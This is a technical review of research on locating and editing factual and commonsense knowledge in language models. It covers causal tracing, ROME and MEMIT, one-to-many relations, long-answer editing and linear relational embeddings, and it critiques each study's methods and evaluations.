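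The success test checks only whether the new object is more probable than the old one. Suppose a model completes "The colour of apples is" with "red" 40% of the time and "green" 10% of the time, and an edit raises "green" to 45% by taking probability from other words. The edit counts as a success because "green" is now more probable than "red". Yet the model still says "red" as often as before, and it should, since apples come in both colours. If the edit had raised "green" only to 35%, it would have counted as a failure, even though the model would have often given each of the two correct answers.

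ROME itself would go much further and push the probability of "green" towards 95%, leaving almost none for "red". CounterFact would give this edit a perfect score, because its score doesn't measure whether the model keeps other answers that are still true. This matters even for some of its encyclopedic facts. One edit changes Pierre Curie's area of work from physics to medicine, and the edited model then describes him as a physician who invented the first vaccine. A person can work in two fields, so learning that Curie had worked in medicine would not normally be a reason to forget that he worked in physics.

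### How models list several answers

Editing papers often define an edit as replacing one object with another. *K-Edit* (2025) uses the example of the British prime minister, where replacement is right because there is only one at a time. But even standard datasets contain one-to-many facts. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 315 of 10,000 triples from CounterFact and 2,242 of 27,738 from ParaRel share both their subject and their relation with another triple. The true numbers are probably higher, because these counts miss any subject that has several objects in reality but only one in the dataset.

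Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied what happens inside a model when it gives several answers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist, or three films with an actor. A model could do this in at least two ways. It could bring up a different answer at each step, or bring up all the answers at every step and hold back those it has already given.

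To find out which, they converted the contribution of each attention and MLP layer at the last token into scores for words, as if it were the output of the final layer. In the middle layers, attention mainly carried information about the subject to the last token. From there on, the MLPs raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including answers already written. Around layer 28, attention began to lower the scores of earlier answers, and the MLPs strengthened the effect. The second account therefore fits better, since the model is already raising the scores of "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou" when it is about to write "Beijing".

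Besides preventing repetition, earlier answers help the MLPs promote new answers, though less strongly than the subject does. Yan and Jia showed this by blocking attention from the last token to the earlier answers and looking at how the MLP contributions changed.

They also ran causal tracing with noise on the subject and, separately, on the earlier answers. In both cases, restoring the most important components raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55. When the noise was on the subject, the MLPs had the most effect in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token, while attention had the most effect in the middle layers at the last token. This broadly matches the pattern that Meng and colleagues describe for single facts. But the tracing measured one answer at each step, so it can't show whether restoring a state brings back the whole set of answers.

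The evidence has limits. Yan and Jia analysed only lists in which all three answers were correct. That kept about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors, partly because their scoring required exact titles. They measured only the three answers that the model went on to give, not other cities it might have named. They also tested each model with just one prompt wording per dataset, which asked for a list. A model that has to complete "A knife is used for" with a single word might behave differently. Still, the study weakens the assumption that a model retrieves only its top answer.

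### Adding an answer without losing the others

ROME's key causes a problem even when each relation has only one answer. In a GPT-style model, the words for the relation usually come after the subject, so the key depends on the subject alone. "A knife is used for" and "A knife is made of" therefore share a key. If two edits share a key but require different values, no single matrix can map the key to both, and MEMIT's least-squares fit maps it to something between them.

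*MEMIT-Merge* (2025) demonstrates this conflict with 100 edits about a person called John Smith. MEMIT succeeded less often on these than on the same relations and objects attached to 100 different subjects. The paper proposes searching for one value that satisfies all of a subject's edits together. *EAMET* (2025) reports a similar pattern over 10,000 edits to three models. Most methods did worse as the number of edited facts per subject rose, while EAMET's own method held steady. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) also argues that the usual practice of editing only one relation per subject hides this kind of interference.

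These papers concern one subject with several relations. A one-to-many relation is harder still, because even the prompt is the same. The example from Wei and colleagues is the Roman Empire, which lay in both Europe and Asia. An edit that replaces Europe with Africa should leave the model with Africa and Asia, but a standard editor may turn both answers into Africa. They therefore define an edit as replacing one set of objects with another:

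$$(s, r, \{\text{Europe}, \text{Asia}\}) \rightarrow (s, r, \{\text{Africa}, \text{Asia}\})$$

Their method, SetKE, pairs each object in the new set with one of the model's predictions. It chooses the pairing with the highest total probability, then adjusts the model to make every object in the new set likely. They tested it on Wikidata facts with at least three objects each. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 95.9% for SetKE, 75.3% for ROME and 61.1% for MEMIT. All three scored about 54% on neighbouring facts, so SetKE was better at writing the new answers but no better at protecting other subjects.

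A much simpler change, joining all the objects into one long target string, also helped. When Wei and colleagues did this for GPT-J, MEMIT's efficacy rose from 67.5% to 82.3% and ROME's from 80.5% to 85.9%, so part of the difficulty seems to come from asking for the objects one at a time. A more direct test of whether an edit preserves answers would ask the edited model to list the continents and check that the list still includes Asia.

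*COMPKE* (2025) uses the same set notation in a test of multi-step questions. One of its edits changes a filming location from Los Angeles alone to San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. CounterFact can't represent this edit, which adds two answers and keeps the old one, because it compares only two rival objects.

The single-answer rule is still in use. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines whether updating a model turns other correct answers into wrong ones. It keeps only facts with a unique or clearly primary object and leaves out one-to-many relations such as HasChild. This is a sound way to measure damage, but the findings may not apply to relations with several answers, where a model could lose two correct answers and keep a third without the loss showing.

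### Objections that apply even to single answers

Some criticisms of localization would hold even if every relation had exactly one object. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will work. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly and found that many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6.

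Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeds about 99% of the time at layer 6, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict there. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other measures of success, another dataset, another model and other editing methods.

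They also tried tasks that seem closer to what tracing measures, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. Tracing did best when the task was to make the model give the true answer from a noisy subject, which is nearly what causal tracing does. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

Some of the defence of tracing comes from its critics. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing tests where the model carries information about a fact, while editing tests where an intervention can best change the answer. Each layer adds to what earlier layers have produced, so a strong edit in one place can override information from another. They explain that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They also accept that tracing correctly identified the last subject token as important, and ROME works better on average there than at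 other tokens.

In the original paper, Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a fact that traces to layer 16 might still be easy to edit at layer 6. They also tested ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits generalized best when made in the middle layers at the last subject token, consistent with the average tracing results.

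These replies are reasonable, but if an edit can succeed in many places, its success in one place is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. The conjecture about middle layers also doesn't explain all of the later results, since ROME's average success on GPT-J was above 96% even at the first layer and at layer 25 of 28. The replies therefore defend causal tracing as an account of how information flows through the model better than they defend the claim that successful edits confirm where facts are stored.

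A different objection is that the result depends on which part of the triple a researcher disturbs. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated causal tracing on 1,207 statements, adding noise to the relation's words instead of the subject's. The important sites moved, and attention in the middle and upper layers now mattered a good deal, as did the higher MLP layers.

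They also edited models through either the relation or the entity. When they used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL through the relation, it scored 99.99% on tests of the relation but only 27.9% on tests of the entity. Edits through the entity carried over much better, scoring 96.1% on the relation tests, although this fell to 74.5% when the prompts were reworded. If a triple were stored as a single unit, the two kinds of edit should have similar effects. Scores for the unedited model would make the comparison easier to interpret, because the relation tests may be easier to pass.

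The tracing result can be reconciled with the original account, in which Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs retrieve facts at the subject and attention then moves them to the end of the prompt. Noise on the relation's words damages the model's information about which fact to retrieve, so it isn't surprising that repairing the damage involves attention. The editing result is harder to reconcile with this account, since it suggests that changing how a model handles "is located in" for the Space Needle may leave much of its other knowledge about the tower's location intact.

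*Knowledge Localization* (2024, published at ICLR 2025) challenges the assumption at the level of individual neurons. It finds widespread exceptions to the common assumption that a model stores each fact in a small set of "knowledge neurons" and uses the same ones however the question is worded. It proposes that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them each time. An editing method based on this idea did 8% and 9% better than two baselines at erasing facts from LLaMA3-8B.

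This challenge applies less directly to ROME, which changes a whole layer's response to a key rather than picking out individual neurons. Two wordings could depend on different neurons in the same layer without contradicting the broader claim about middle MLPs. ROME's paraphrase score of 96.4% also shows that an edit made with one wording usually carries over to others. But CounterFact's paraphrases keep the subject's name, so the key at the end of the name stays nearly the same whatever follows it. The score therefore doesn't measure whether an edit made for "Paris" would also change the answer to a question about "the French capital".

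## Tracing and editing commonsense statements inside models

Commonsense prompts rarely have one answer to trace, and researchers have dealt with this in two ways. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, asked models whether a statement is plausible, so that the answer is always "True" or "False". Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, let models answer in their own words and measured how close their answers came to the one in a database. Gupta and colleagues found that early MLP layers mattered most, while Huang and colleagues reported that commonsense knowledge is dispersed over MLP and attention layers. The two experiments differ so much that these conclusions may not actually conflict.

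### Plausibility as a true-or-false question

Gupta and colleagues used two collections of short subject-verb-object statements that people had labelled plausible or implausible. PEP3k has 3,062 statements about common and uncommon physical events, such as "A man swallows a paintball". 20Q has 5,096 statements that crowdworkers wrote during games of Twenty Questions, such as "Sunglasses block sun".

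They chose this format because a prompt like "People eat" has several good endings. The format also changes the task from recall to recognition, since a model could accept "People eat bread" even if it is unlikely to produce it.

Without further training, GPT-2 XL performed at about chance, correctly classifying 51.30% of PEP3k statements and 51.87% of 20Q statements. The correction for competing wordings proposed by Holtzman and colleagues raised the PEP3k figure only to 52.94%. Causal tracing of this model showed no clear pattern, as one would expect of a model performing at chance. If the probability it assigns to "True" depends little on the statement, adding noise to the statement won't lower that probability much, so restoring a hidden state can't recover much.

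Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on labelled statements, 1,225 from PEP3k or 2,006 from 20Q. Accuracy on other statements rose to 77.12% for PEP3k and 73.96% for 20Q. Tracing now showed strong effects in the early layers, at the words they had added noise to. To separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, they repeated the tracing while holding one or the other at its corrupted values. Blocking the MLPs made a clear difference in the early layers. On PEP3k, the effect peaked at layer 5 of 48 when the noise was on the subject or the verb, and at layer 12 when it was on the object. In Meng and colleagues' work on facts, which used the same model, restoring a state at the last subject token helped most at layer 15.

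The fine-tuning makes this result hard to interpret. Just over a thousand short statements can't contain enough information to judge new ones with 77% accuracy, so the model must have drawn on things it learned earlier. Perhaps it could already distinguish plausible statements from implausible ones, and fine-tuning taught it to express this as "True" or "False". Or fine-tuning may have built a new way of combining loose associations into a judgment, possibly in the early layers. Tracing the fine-tuned model can't distinguish these possibilities. It would help to fine-tune the same model on true and false encyclopedic statements and see whether the important layers shift in the same way.

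### Subject, verb and object

Researchers tracing facts usually add noise only to the subject, but in a plausibility question the input also includes the verb and the object, and changing any of the three can change the answer. "A man swallows a paintball" becomes plausible if "paintball" is replaced with "grape", or "swallows" with "fires". Gupta and colleagues therefore corrupted the subject, verb and object in turn, and tried editing the model at the last token of each.

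The choice of token also determines which parts of a statement an edit can respond to. In "Soil absorbs oil", the hidden state at "soil" can reflect only the subject. The state at "absorbs" can reflect the subject and the verb, and the state at "oil" can reflect the whole statement.

Their method, MEMIT-CSK, extends MEMIT by trying all three tokens instead of only the subject and by considering more ways of choosing layers. MEMIT edits a window of five layers that ends at the layer with the largest tracing effect. Suppose the effects in the first nine layers are 0, .1, .2, .3, .5, .4, .4, .3 and .2. MEMIT would choose layers 1 to 5, where the average effect is .22. Layers 4 to 8 have an average of .38, so MEMIT-CSK would try those too and keep whichever window worked better on a validation set.

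These changes raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score from 90.51 to 95.09 on PEP3k's validation set, where editing at the verb worked best. On 20Q's validation set, the score rose from 90.32 to 92.31. The best 20Q edit was still at the subject, as in ordinary MEMIT, so that smaller gain must have come from the layers and other settings.

### Repairing mistakes

The main experiment compared two ways of correcting the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL's mistakes on a separate set of statements, editing the model and fine-tuning it further on those mistakes. One version of the further fine-tuning ran for a fixed number of training rounds, and the other stopped at whichever round gave the best score.

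| Method | PEP3k F1 | Mistakes fixed | Correct verdicts lost | 20Q F1 | Mistakes fixed | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.47 | 0% | 0% | 75.77 | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning, fixed rounds | 56.89 | 98.9% | 55.3% | 48.02 | 88.6% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning, best round | 80.93 | 50.8% | 9.8% | 77.36 | 31.0% | 7.8% |
| Edit at the subject | 84.72 | 77.2% | 13.0% | 86.46 | 65.7% | 6.9% |
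| Edit at the verb | **91.90** | 88.3% | 7.0% | 79.03 | 35.9% | 7.1% |
| Edit at the object | 86.69 | 72.8% | 9.0% | **88.09** | 76.6% | 8.2% |

Before editing, the model misjudged about 360 of 1,531 PEP3k statements. Editing at the verb fixed roughly 318 of these errors but made about 82 correct judgments wrong. The comparison does not seem unfair to fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the best fine-tuning round using scores on these same statements, but chose the edit settings using the validation set. However, the F1 scores of 91.90 and 88.09 mainly show that the supplied corrections changed the model's answers, and don't measure how well it judges new statements.

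The best position was the verb for PEP3k and the object for 20Q, and the same was true for GPT-2 Large, a smaller model. Gupta and colleagues leave the reason open. A plausible explanation is that PEP3k's statements often depend on what an action such as swallowing, absorbing or kicking physically requires, so the verb carries much of the relevant information. Many statements in a guessing game are about what a thing has or does and use general verbs, as in "Furnishings make noise", so the object would matter more.

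This difference between datasets is less settled than the table suggests. On the 20Q validation set, editing at the subject scored slightly higher than editing at the object (92.31 against 91.12). Choosing the position based on that result would have given a score of 86.46 on the main set, still well above fine-tuning. On PEP3k's validation set, the verb beat the object by less than a point.

### How far the edits spread

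Someone who learns that soil absorbs oil should also accept that dirt absorbs oil, but not that soil absorbs fire. To test this, Gupta and colleagues used GPT-3 to write variations on the statements that both GPT-2 models had misjudged. Every row of the table except the last gives the share of correct verdicts on the PEP3k variations.

| Variation | No repair | Edit at the subject | Edit at the verb | Edit at the object |
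|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar subject ("Dirt absorbs oil") | 21.0% | 27.8% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
| Similar verb ("Soil consumes oil") | 23.5% | 56.8% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| Similar object ("Soil absorbs grease") | 23.3% | 58.7% | 71.1% | 27.9% |
| Paraphrase ("Dirt soaks up oil") | 33.6% | 47.9% | 37.4% | 44.0% |
| Supporting reason ("Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil") | 31.1% | 35.8% | 31.1% | 34.7% |
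| Verdicts that should stay the same and did | 100% | 72.7% | 58.2% | 58.0% |

Each edit generalized poorly when a synonym replaced the word the researchers had targeted. After an edit at "soil", the model usually accepted "Soil consumes oil" but seldom "Dirt absorbs oil". The edit seems to tie the new judgment to a particular word more than to the concept.

The method may work less well than even its better results suggest. After an edit at the verb, the model gave the right verdict on 71.1% of statements with a similar object. But it also changed its verdict on about 43% of statements with a different object, which the edit should not have affected. Some of its apparent understanding of synonyms is therefore probably a tendency to give the new verdict whenever the same subject and verb appear.

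The verb edit had the best F1 score, but it improved results only slightly on paraphrases and not at all on supporting reasons. On 20Q, the object edit raised paraphrases from 33.7% to 47.9%, but supporting reasons only from 39.4% to 41.9%. The best round of fine-tuning did better than editing on PEP3k's supporting reasons, at 55.7%, but not on 20Q's, at 35.4%.

The low scores don't all reflect failed edits, because some of the test statements are poor. The dataset labels "Furnishings make noise" as false and therefore also labels "Furniture can be noisy" as false, although chairs can creak. One of the supporting reasons that the model is supposed to label as true is "Inanimate objects cannot make noise", which is false because alarm clocks make noise. The fine-tuned model also labeled most supporting reasons as false before any edit, perhaps because they are longer than the statements it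 was trained on.

Gupta and colleagues also traced the repaired models. Noise and restoration at the verb had an effect of 0.468 after the verb edit and 0.200 after fine-tuning. They take this as confirming the link between tracing and editing. It shows that the edit took effect where they made it, but an edit that writes a verdict into the verb's hidden state should make that state important, so the result is weak evidence about where the original model kept its knowledge.

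### Free-text answers from ATOMIC

Huang and colleagues built a dataset called CKEBench from ATOMIC's 23 relations, rewriting each relation as a phrase. It has 15,600 items, and the answers average 16 tokens. In one item, the prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" and the answer is "live happily ever after".

Their tracing method adds noise to the text before the relation phrase and restores hidden states in the usual way. Since the answers are whole phrases, Huang and colleagues don't measure the probability of a particular token. They have the model write an answer, ask GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate how similar it is to the expected one, and average the two ratings:

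$$P_{l} = \frac{S_1^{l} + S_2^{l}}{2}$$

where $S_1^l$ and $S_2^l$ are the two ratings after restoring a state at layer $l$. This has a real advantage, because a model that answers "have a happy life together" can get credit for it.

Unlike the indirect effect, this score doesn't subtract the result of the corrupted run. A model that can no longer tell who is getting married might still write that PersonX wants "to be happy", which resembles many ATOMIC answers. Every layer would then score above zero even if restoring it changed nothing, and the knowledge would look more spread across layers than it is.

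The paper also gives little evidence for its direct comparison with factual knowledge. It compares the trace for one fact, that Apple owns Beats Music, with the trace for one commonsense item. The prompt for that item says that PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is "being solipsist and insolent", and the expected answer is that others "want to to stop what they're doing". This is a very atypical example of common sense. Huang and colleagues also replaced PersonX with several people's names and kept only the locations that the traces shared, so that the result wouldn't depend on a particular name. They still found effects in both MLP and attention layers.

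The larger analysis covers 2,300 items, 100 for each relation, and treats the three highest-scoring layers for each item as the places where the model stores it. The top MLP layers were mainly in the early and middle parts of the network, while the top attention layers were scattered over most of it. This is a better sample, but it has no matching set of facts. The top-three rule is also a problem because it selects three layers even when all the scores are nearly equal. If the differences between attention layers were mostly noise, the method would produce the same scatter.

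The models may also have been unable to give the right answers in the first place. On CKEBench's main measure of whether a model gives the target answer, unedited GPT-J scored 14.5 and unedited LLaMA-2 scored 18.7. The account of the tracing doesn't mention keeping only items that the model answered well. If the model would have got most items wrong anyway, a scattered pattern may be the free-text equivalent of what Gupta and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL before fine-tuning.

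### Two readings of near-zero similarity

Huang and colleagues support their tracing with an analysis of what each layer does during recall, using 1,150 facts and 1,150 commonsense items. They compare the hidden state that enters a layer with the one that comes out, using the cosine of the angle between them. They also convert both states into predictions, take the 50 most likely tokens from each, and measure the overlap:

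$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of tokens. A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changed the leading predictions, and a value near 0 means that it replaced nearly all of them.

In describing the design, the paper assumes that a similarity near zero marks the layers with the greatest impact. In describing the results, it takes a similarity near zero to mean that a layer is "not very helpful for the final prediction". These readings are opposites, and they lead to different conclusions from the same reported curves:

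| Meaning of near-zero similarity | Layers that matter for facts | Layers that matter for common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Large contribution | MLPs outside the middle of the network, and most attention layers | Early and middle MLPs, and most attention layers |
| Small contribution | Middle MLPs, and few attention layers | Later MLPs, and few attention layers |

The paper's conclusion that common sense is mainly in early and middle MLPs and most attention layers requires the reading in the top row, but the usual finding about facts, which the paper also accepts, requires the one in the bottom row. The similarity is near zero in most attention layers for both kinds of knowledge, so under either reading the analysis doesn't clearly support the claim that common sense depends on attention more than facts do.

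Low similarity may not indicate either thing. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a cosine close to zero, so a low cosine may mean only that a layer's output points in a new direction. An intervention would be needed to show that the output has anything to do with the answer.

### Editing MLP and attention layers together

Huang and colleagues think each piece of common sense may be in different layers, so their editing method, DEM, chooses which layers to edit for each prompt. It picks the three layers where the last token's input and output hidden states have a cosine similarity closest to zero. It then searches for changes to the MLP and attention outputs that would make the model give the target answer, and updates the weights of both with the same kind of least-squares formula as MEMIT.

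DEM did better than the other methods tested, including PMET, a related editing method. The table shows the GPT-J results, judged by GPT-4, and includes versions of DEM that lack one component. The "commonsense" score appears to measure whether an edit still works when real names replace PersonX.

| Method | Target answer | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.5 | 7.2 |
| MEMIT | 45.6 | 21.8 |
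| PMET | 56.8 | 27.9 |
| DEM | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| DEM without choosing layers for each item | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| DEM on MLP layers only | 58.5 | 40.1 |
| DEM on attention layers only | 18.8 | 9.3 |

The last two rows fit poorly with the paper's claim that attention layers are crucial. Leaving out the attention edits lowered each measure by less than two points, while leaving out the MLP edits returned the scores close to their values before editing. Choosing layers separately for each item made little difference to the target answers but raised the commonsense score by about ten points.

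These results appear to support Gupta and colleagues' view that MLPs are the useful place to edit commonsense knowledge. But evidence in the previous section suggests that the best place to edit isn't necessarily where a model stores the knowledge. The attention result may also reflect the update formula, which MEMIT's developers designed for MLPs. Editing attention works much better with a different way of updating the weights.

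In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested their method, UnKE, which edits a whole layer by gradient descent, on long answers about people and events. On a measure of how closely the output matches the target in meaning, editing both the MLP and attention scored 99.6, compared with 95.4 for the MLP alone and 92.7 for attention alone.

### What differs between the two experiments

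| | Gupta and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Short claims from PEP3k and 20Q | Events and inferences from ATOMIC |
| Answer | "True" or "False" | Free text, averaging 16 tokens |
| Preparation | Fine-tuned on the task | No fine-tuning on the task |
| Items traced | Ones the model judged correctly | No stated filter |
| Tracing score | Rise in the right label's probability | Rated similarity of the restored answer |
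| Models edited | GPT-2 Large and XL | GPT-J and LLaMA-2 |
| Conclusion | Early MLP layers | MLP and attention layers, dispersed |

Any of these differences could affect how concentrated the tracing results look. Also, neither study ran a large set of encyclopedic statements through exactly the same tracing procedure it used for commonsense statements. Both mainly compare their results with findings about facts from earlier papers, which used other prompts and scores.

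Answer length is the difference with the best evidence. In *AnyEdit*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025) cut the long texts they wanted a model to learn to different lengths, then traced and edited them in Llama-3. As the answers got longer, the causal tracing effect shrank and MEMIT's edits worked less well. Since the items were the same, the kind of knowledge can't explain the change.

Part of the reason may be that longer answers have lower probabilities. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.8, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and a 16-token answer has one of about 0.03, which leaves little for restoration to recover. Huang and colleagues' similarity ratings avoid this problem. But a single hidden state in the prompt also has less influence on the later words of an answer. Once a model has written "live happily", it can add "ever after" with almost no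 information about who is getting married. Jiang and colleagues argue similarly, citing evidence that the dependence between tokens weakens with distance.

They also found that edits worked less well when the model had originally given the target a low probability, as it often did with code and mathematical derivations. Free-text commonsense answers are probably harder to edit for the same reason, since each can be worded in many ways. The effects of length and low probability are hard to separate, because longer answers tend to be less probable.

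Deng and colleagues tested whether the choice of layers matters differently for editing simple facts and long answers. They moved MEMIT's five-layer window through the network, editing both facts from CounterFact and long passages. The choice of layers hardly affected success in either case. They conclude that models don't store knowledge locally, but that goes further than the result supports, because an edit can succeed at a layer without the knowledge being stored there. A more modest conclusion is that when researchers treat short facts and long text alike, the two don't obviously differ in how much the choice of layer matters.

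The choice of token still mattered a great deal for ordinary facts. When Deng and colleagues edited at the last token of the question instead of the subject, ROME's accuracy on facts fell from 77.9% to 44.1% and MEMIT's from 74.8% to 37.6%. This is another reason to be careful with commonsense items, where the subject can be unclear. In "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", it could be the person, the payment of a compliment or the whole event. Huang and colleagues added noise to everything before the relation phrase, a much larger and more varied target than a building's name.

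### Editing long passages

UnKE and AnyEdit mainly address the difficulty of editing long answers. UnKE changes the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which can draw on everything before it, instead of locating a subject. It searches for a state at layer 7 that would lead the model to write the whole target text. It then trains that layer to produce that state, with penalties for changing how the layer handles the prompt's earlier tokens and a sample of ordinary text.

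AnyEdit divides the target $Y$ into chunks and treats each as a separate edit. The chain rule of probability makes this possible:

$$-\log P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log P(Y_k \mid X, Y_1, \ldots, Y_{k-1})$$

AnyEdit adjusts the hidden state at a single token just before chunk $Y_k$ so that the model writes $Y_k$ after the prompt $X$ and the earlier chunks. Each adjusted state therefore only has to control a short stretch of text. On UnKEBench, Deng and colleagues' test of long answers, the similarity of Llama-3's answers to the target rose from 76.2 with MEMIT to 97.8 with AnyEdit. Adding AnyEdit to existing editors made each edit take about a quarter longer. *AnyEdit++* (2026) continues this work on long-form editing, using a measure called Bayesian surprise.

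An edit can apparently teach a model to recite a passage without making most of its contents available for other questions. After UnKE edits, LLaMA-2 reproduced the target passages almost word for word but scored only 42.5 out of 100 on questions about their details. After MEMIT edits, it scored 26.4. When Deng and colleagues put the passage in the prompt instead, the unedited model scored 94.6. They consider this a kind of cheating because it doesn't change the model, but the score shows that the questions could be answered from the text.

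These studies mostly concern encyclopedic subjects, such as what a politician contributed to British law, and don't test commonsense knowledge as such. But facts also become difficult to trace and edit when the answer is a paragraph, which makes it harder to attribute Huang and colleagues' results to common sense.

### Concepts and everyday procedures

In *ConKE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make commonsense edits spread by editing general concepts as well as particular events. They gave models events from AbstractATOMIC, a version of ATOMIC that includes more abstract events, and asked for a relation and an answer. VERA, a model trained to rate the plausibility of commonsense statements, scored each result from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 became candidates for editing.

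GPT-4o then rewrote each correction at a more general level and generated new instances of the general version. A correction about adopting a cat, for example, might become one about adopting a pet and then one about adopting a rabbit. This produced about 160,000 triples, which Zhang and colleagues used to edit four models of roughly six to eight billion parameters with ROME, MEMIT and GRACE. The edited models gave more plausible answers about new events, and the best one also improved on five tests of commonsense reasoning. MEMIT did better with the added concepts than without them.

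This is a better test of spread than asking about the edited statements again. The main weakness is that VERA both selected what to correct and graded the results, so a model could improve partly by learning what VERA scores highly. Two experts checked a sample of 200 answers and saw similar improvements, but they judged answers that had passed VERA's filter, so they couldn't catch good answers that VERA had rejected. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that common sense has no stable ground truth, because it varies with context and culture.

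Their results are not evidence of where models store commonsense knowledge. GRACE was one of the two best methods, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its corrections in a separate dictionary. If a correction stored outside the network works about as well as one written into an MLP, a successful MLP edit can't show that the knowledge was already there.

*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) edits encyclopedic facts and tests the edits on everyday procedures. One edit changes the manufacturer of the Panamera, a car, from Porsche to Ford. The test question is how to book a maintenance service for a Panamera, which requires knowing which company to contact. GPT-4 writes the steps using the old fact, and Li and colleagues cut the text just before "Porsche". The edited model then has to assign "Ford" a higher probability than "Porsche" as the next word.

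On 1,830 edits from CounterFact, ROME's success with GPT-2 XL fell from almost 100% on the original prompt to 74.8% in these procedures. With Llama-3, ROME's success fell to 90.2% and MEMIT's fell from 98.6% to 58.9%. Across methods, success in the procedures averaged 27% lower than on CounterFact's ordinary paraphrases. When Llama-3 wrote the whole procedure itself, GPT-4 rated how well the text fitted the edited fact, giving 4.3 out of 7 after ROME edits and 2.5 for the unedited model.

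Gupta and colleagues' edits to commonsense statements carried over poorly to paraphrases and reasons. Li and colleagues found a related weakness with facts that have one clear answer, so the problem may lie largely in how these methods write corrections rather than in anything specific to commonsense. The tests are too different to compare the size of the drop.

### The comparison that is missing

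ConKE, ScEdit, UnKE and AnyEdit all include newer models than GPT-2, but none of them repeats Gupta and colleagues' tracing with a matched set of facts. A controlled comparison would need to vary the kind of knowledge separately from the number of correct answers. Four groups of prompts would be enough to start with:

| | One correct answer | Several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | The capital of a country | A country's neighbours |
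| Commonsense | The number of legs on a spider | The uses of a knife |

Each answer should be a single token, and the model should complete the prompts equally often and with similar confidence in each group. For the groups with several answers, the researcher would collect a full list from people or reference sources and measure the probability of the whole list as well as of each answer. The researcher would use the same model, noise and scoring throughout.

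A more dispersed tracing effect in both commonsense groups would be good evidence that the kind of knowledge matters. If the effect were instead more dispersed in both groups with several answers, the number of answers would be the more likely cause. To avoid mistaking noise for dispersion, the researcher could choose the three most important layers using half the prompts and measure how much those layers recover on the other half.

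A second stage could put the same knowledge into true-or-false form. Newer models could probably classify many of these statements accurately without fine-tuning, which would remove one of the largest uncertainties in Gupta and colleagues' result. If a model still needed fine-tuning, the researcher would train it on equal numbers of encyclopedic and commonsense statements. The researcher could also lengthen the answers in all four groups by the same amount to test whether common sense becomes dispersed faster than facts.

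Matching would exclude most of ATOMIC, because few of its answers are one token long and hardly any of its questions about what PersonX wants have a list of answers that anyone could call complete. A matched experiment would cover facts about spiders' legs and the uses of knives, but researchers would still have to test whether the result holds for what people want when they are about to get married.

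## Decoding relations with linear maps

Hernandez and colleagues come closer to this matched comparison than either of the tracing studies, because they put 26 factual and eight commonsense relations through the same procedure. They asked whether, for a given relation, the many layers of complicated computation between a subject's hidden state and the model's answer behave like one linear map. In GPT-J, they nearly do for the capitals of countries and hardly do for the chief executives of companies, with the commonsense relations spread between the two.

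### How a linear relational embedding works

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the hidden state at "Davis" after one of the earlier layers. Let $o$ be the final-layer state at "the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". The model's computation from one to the other is some function $F$, so that $o = F(s)$. A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates it as

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

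where $W$ is a matrix, $b$ is a constant vector and $\beta$ is a single number that makes the map steeper. The same $W$ and $b$ have to work for every musician.

Hernandez and colleagues get $W$ from the model itself. For a particular subject $s_i$, the Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Close to $s_i$, the function is therefore roughly

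$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i)$$

Nothing guarantees that this approximation will hold for a different musician. They calculate it for eight subjects and average the results:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \left[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right]$$

In GPT-J, $W$ contains nearly 17 million numbers. Eight examples would normally be far too few to estimate them, but each Jacobian reflects the model's own weights. An ordinary linear regression on eight examples did worse.

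The formula includes $\beta$ because the averaged slope was too shallow. Averaged over relations, the map matched the model's answer 43% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 59% of the time with the chosen value of 2.25. With $\beta = 0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but it still matched 17% of the time.

### Testing the map in both directions

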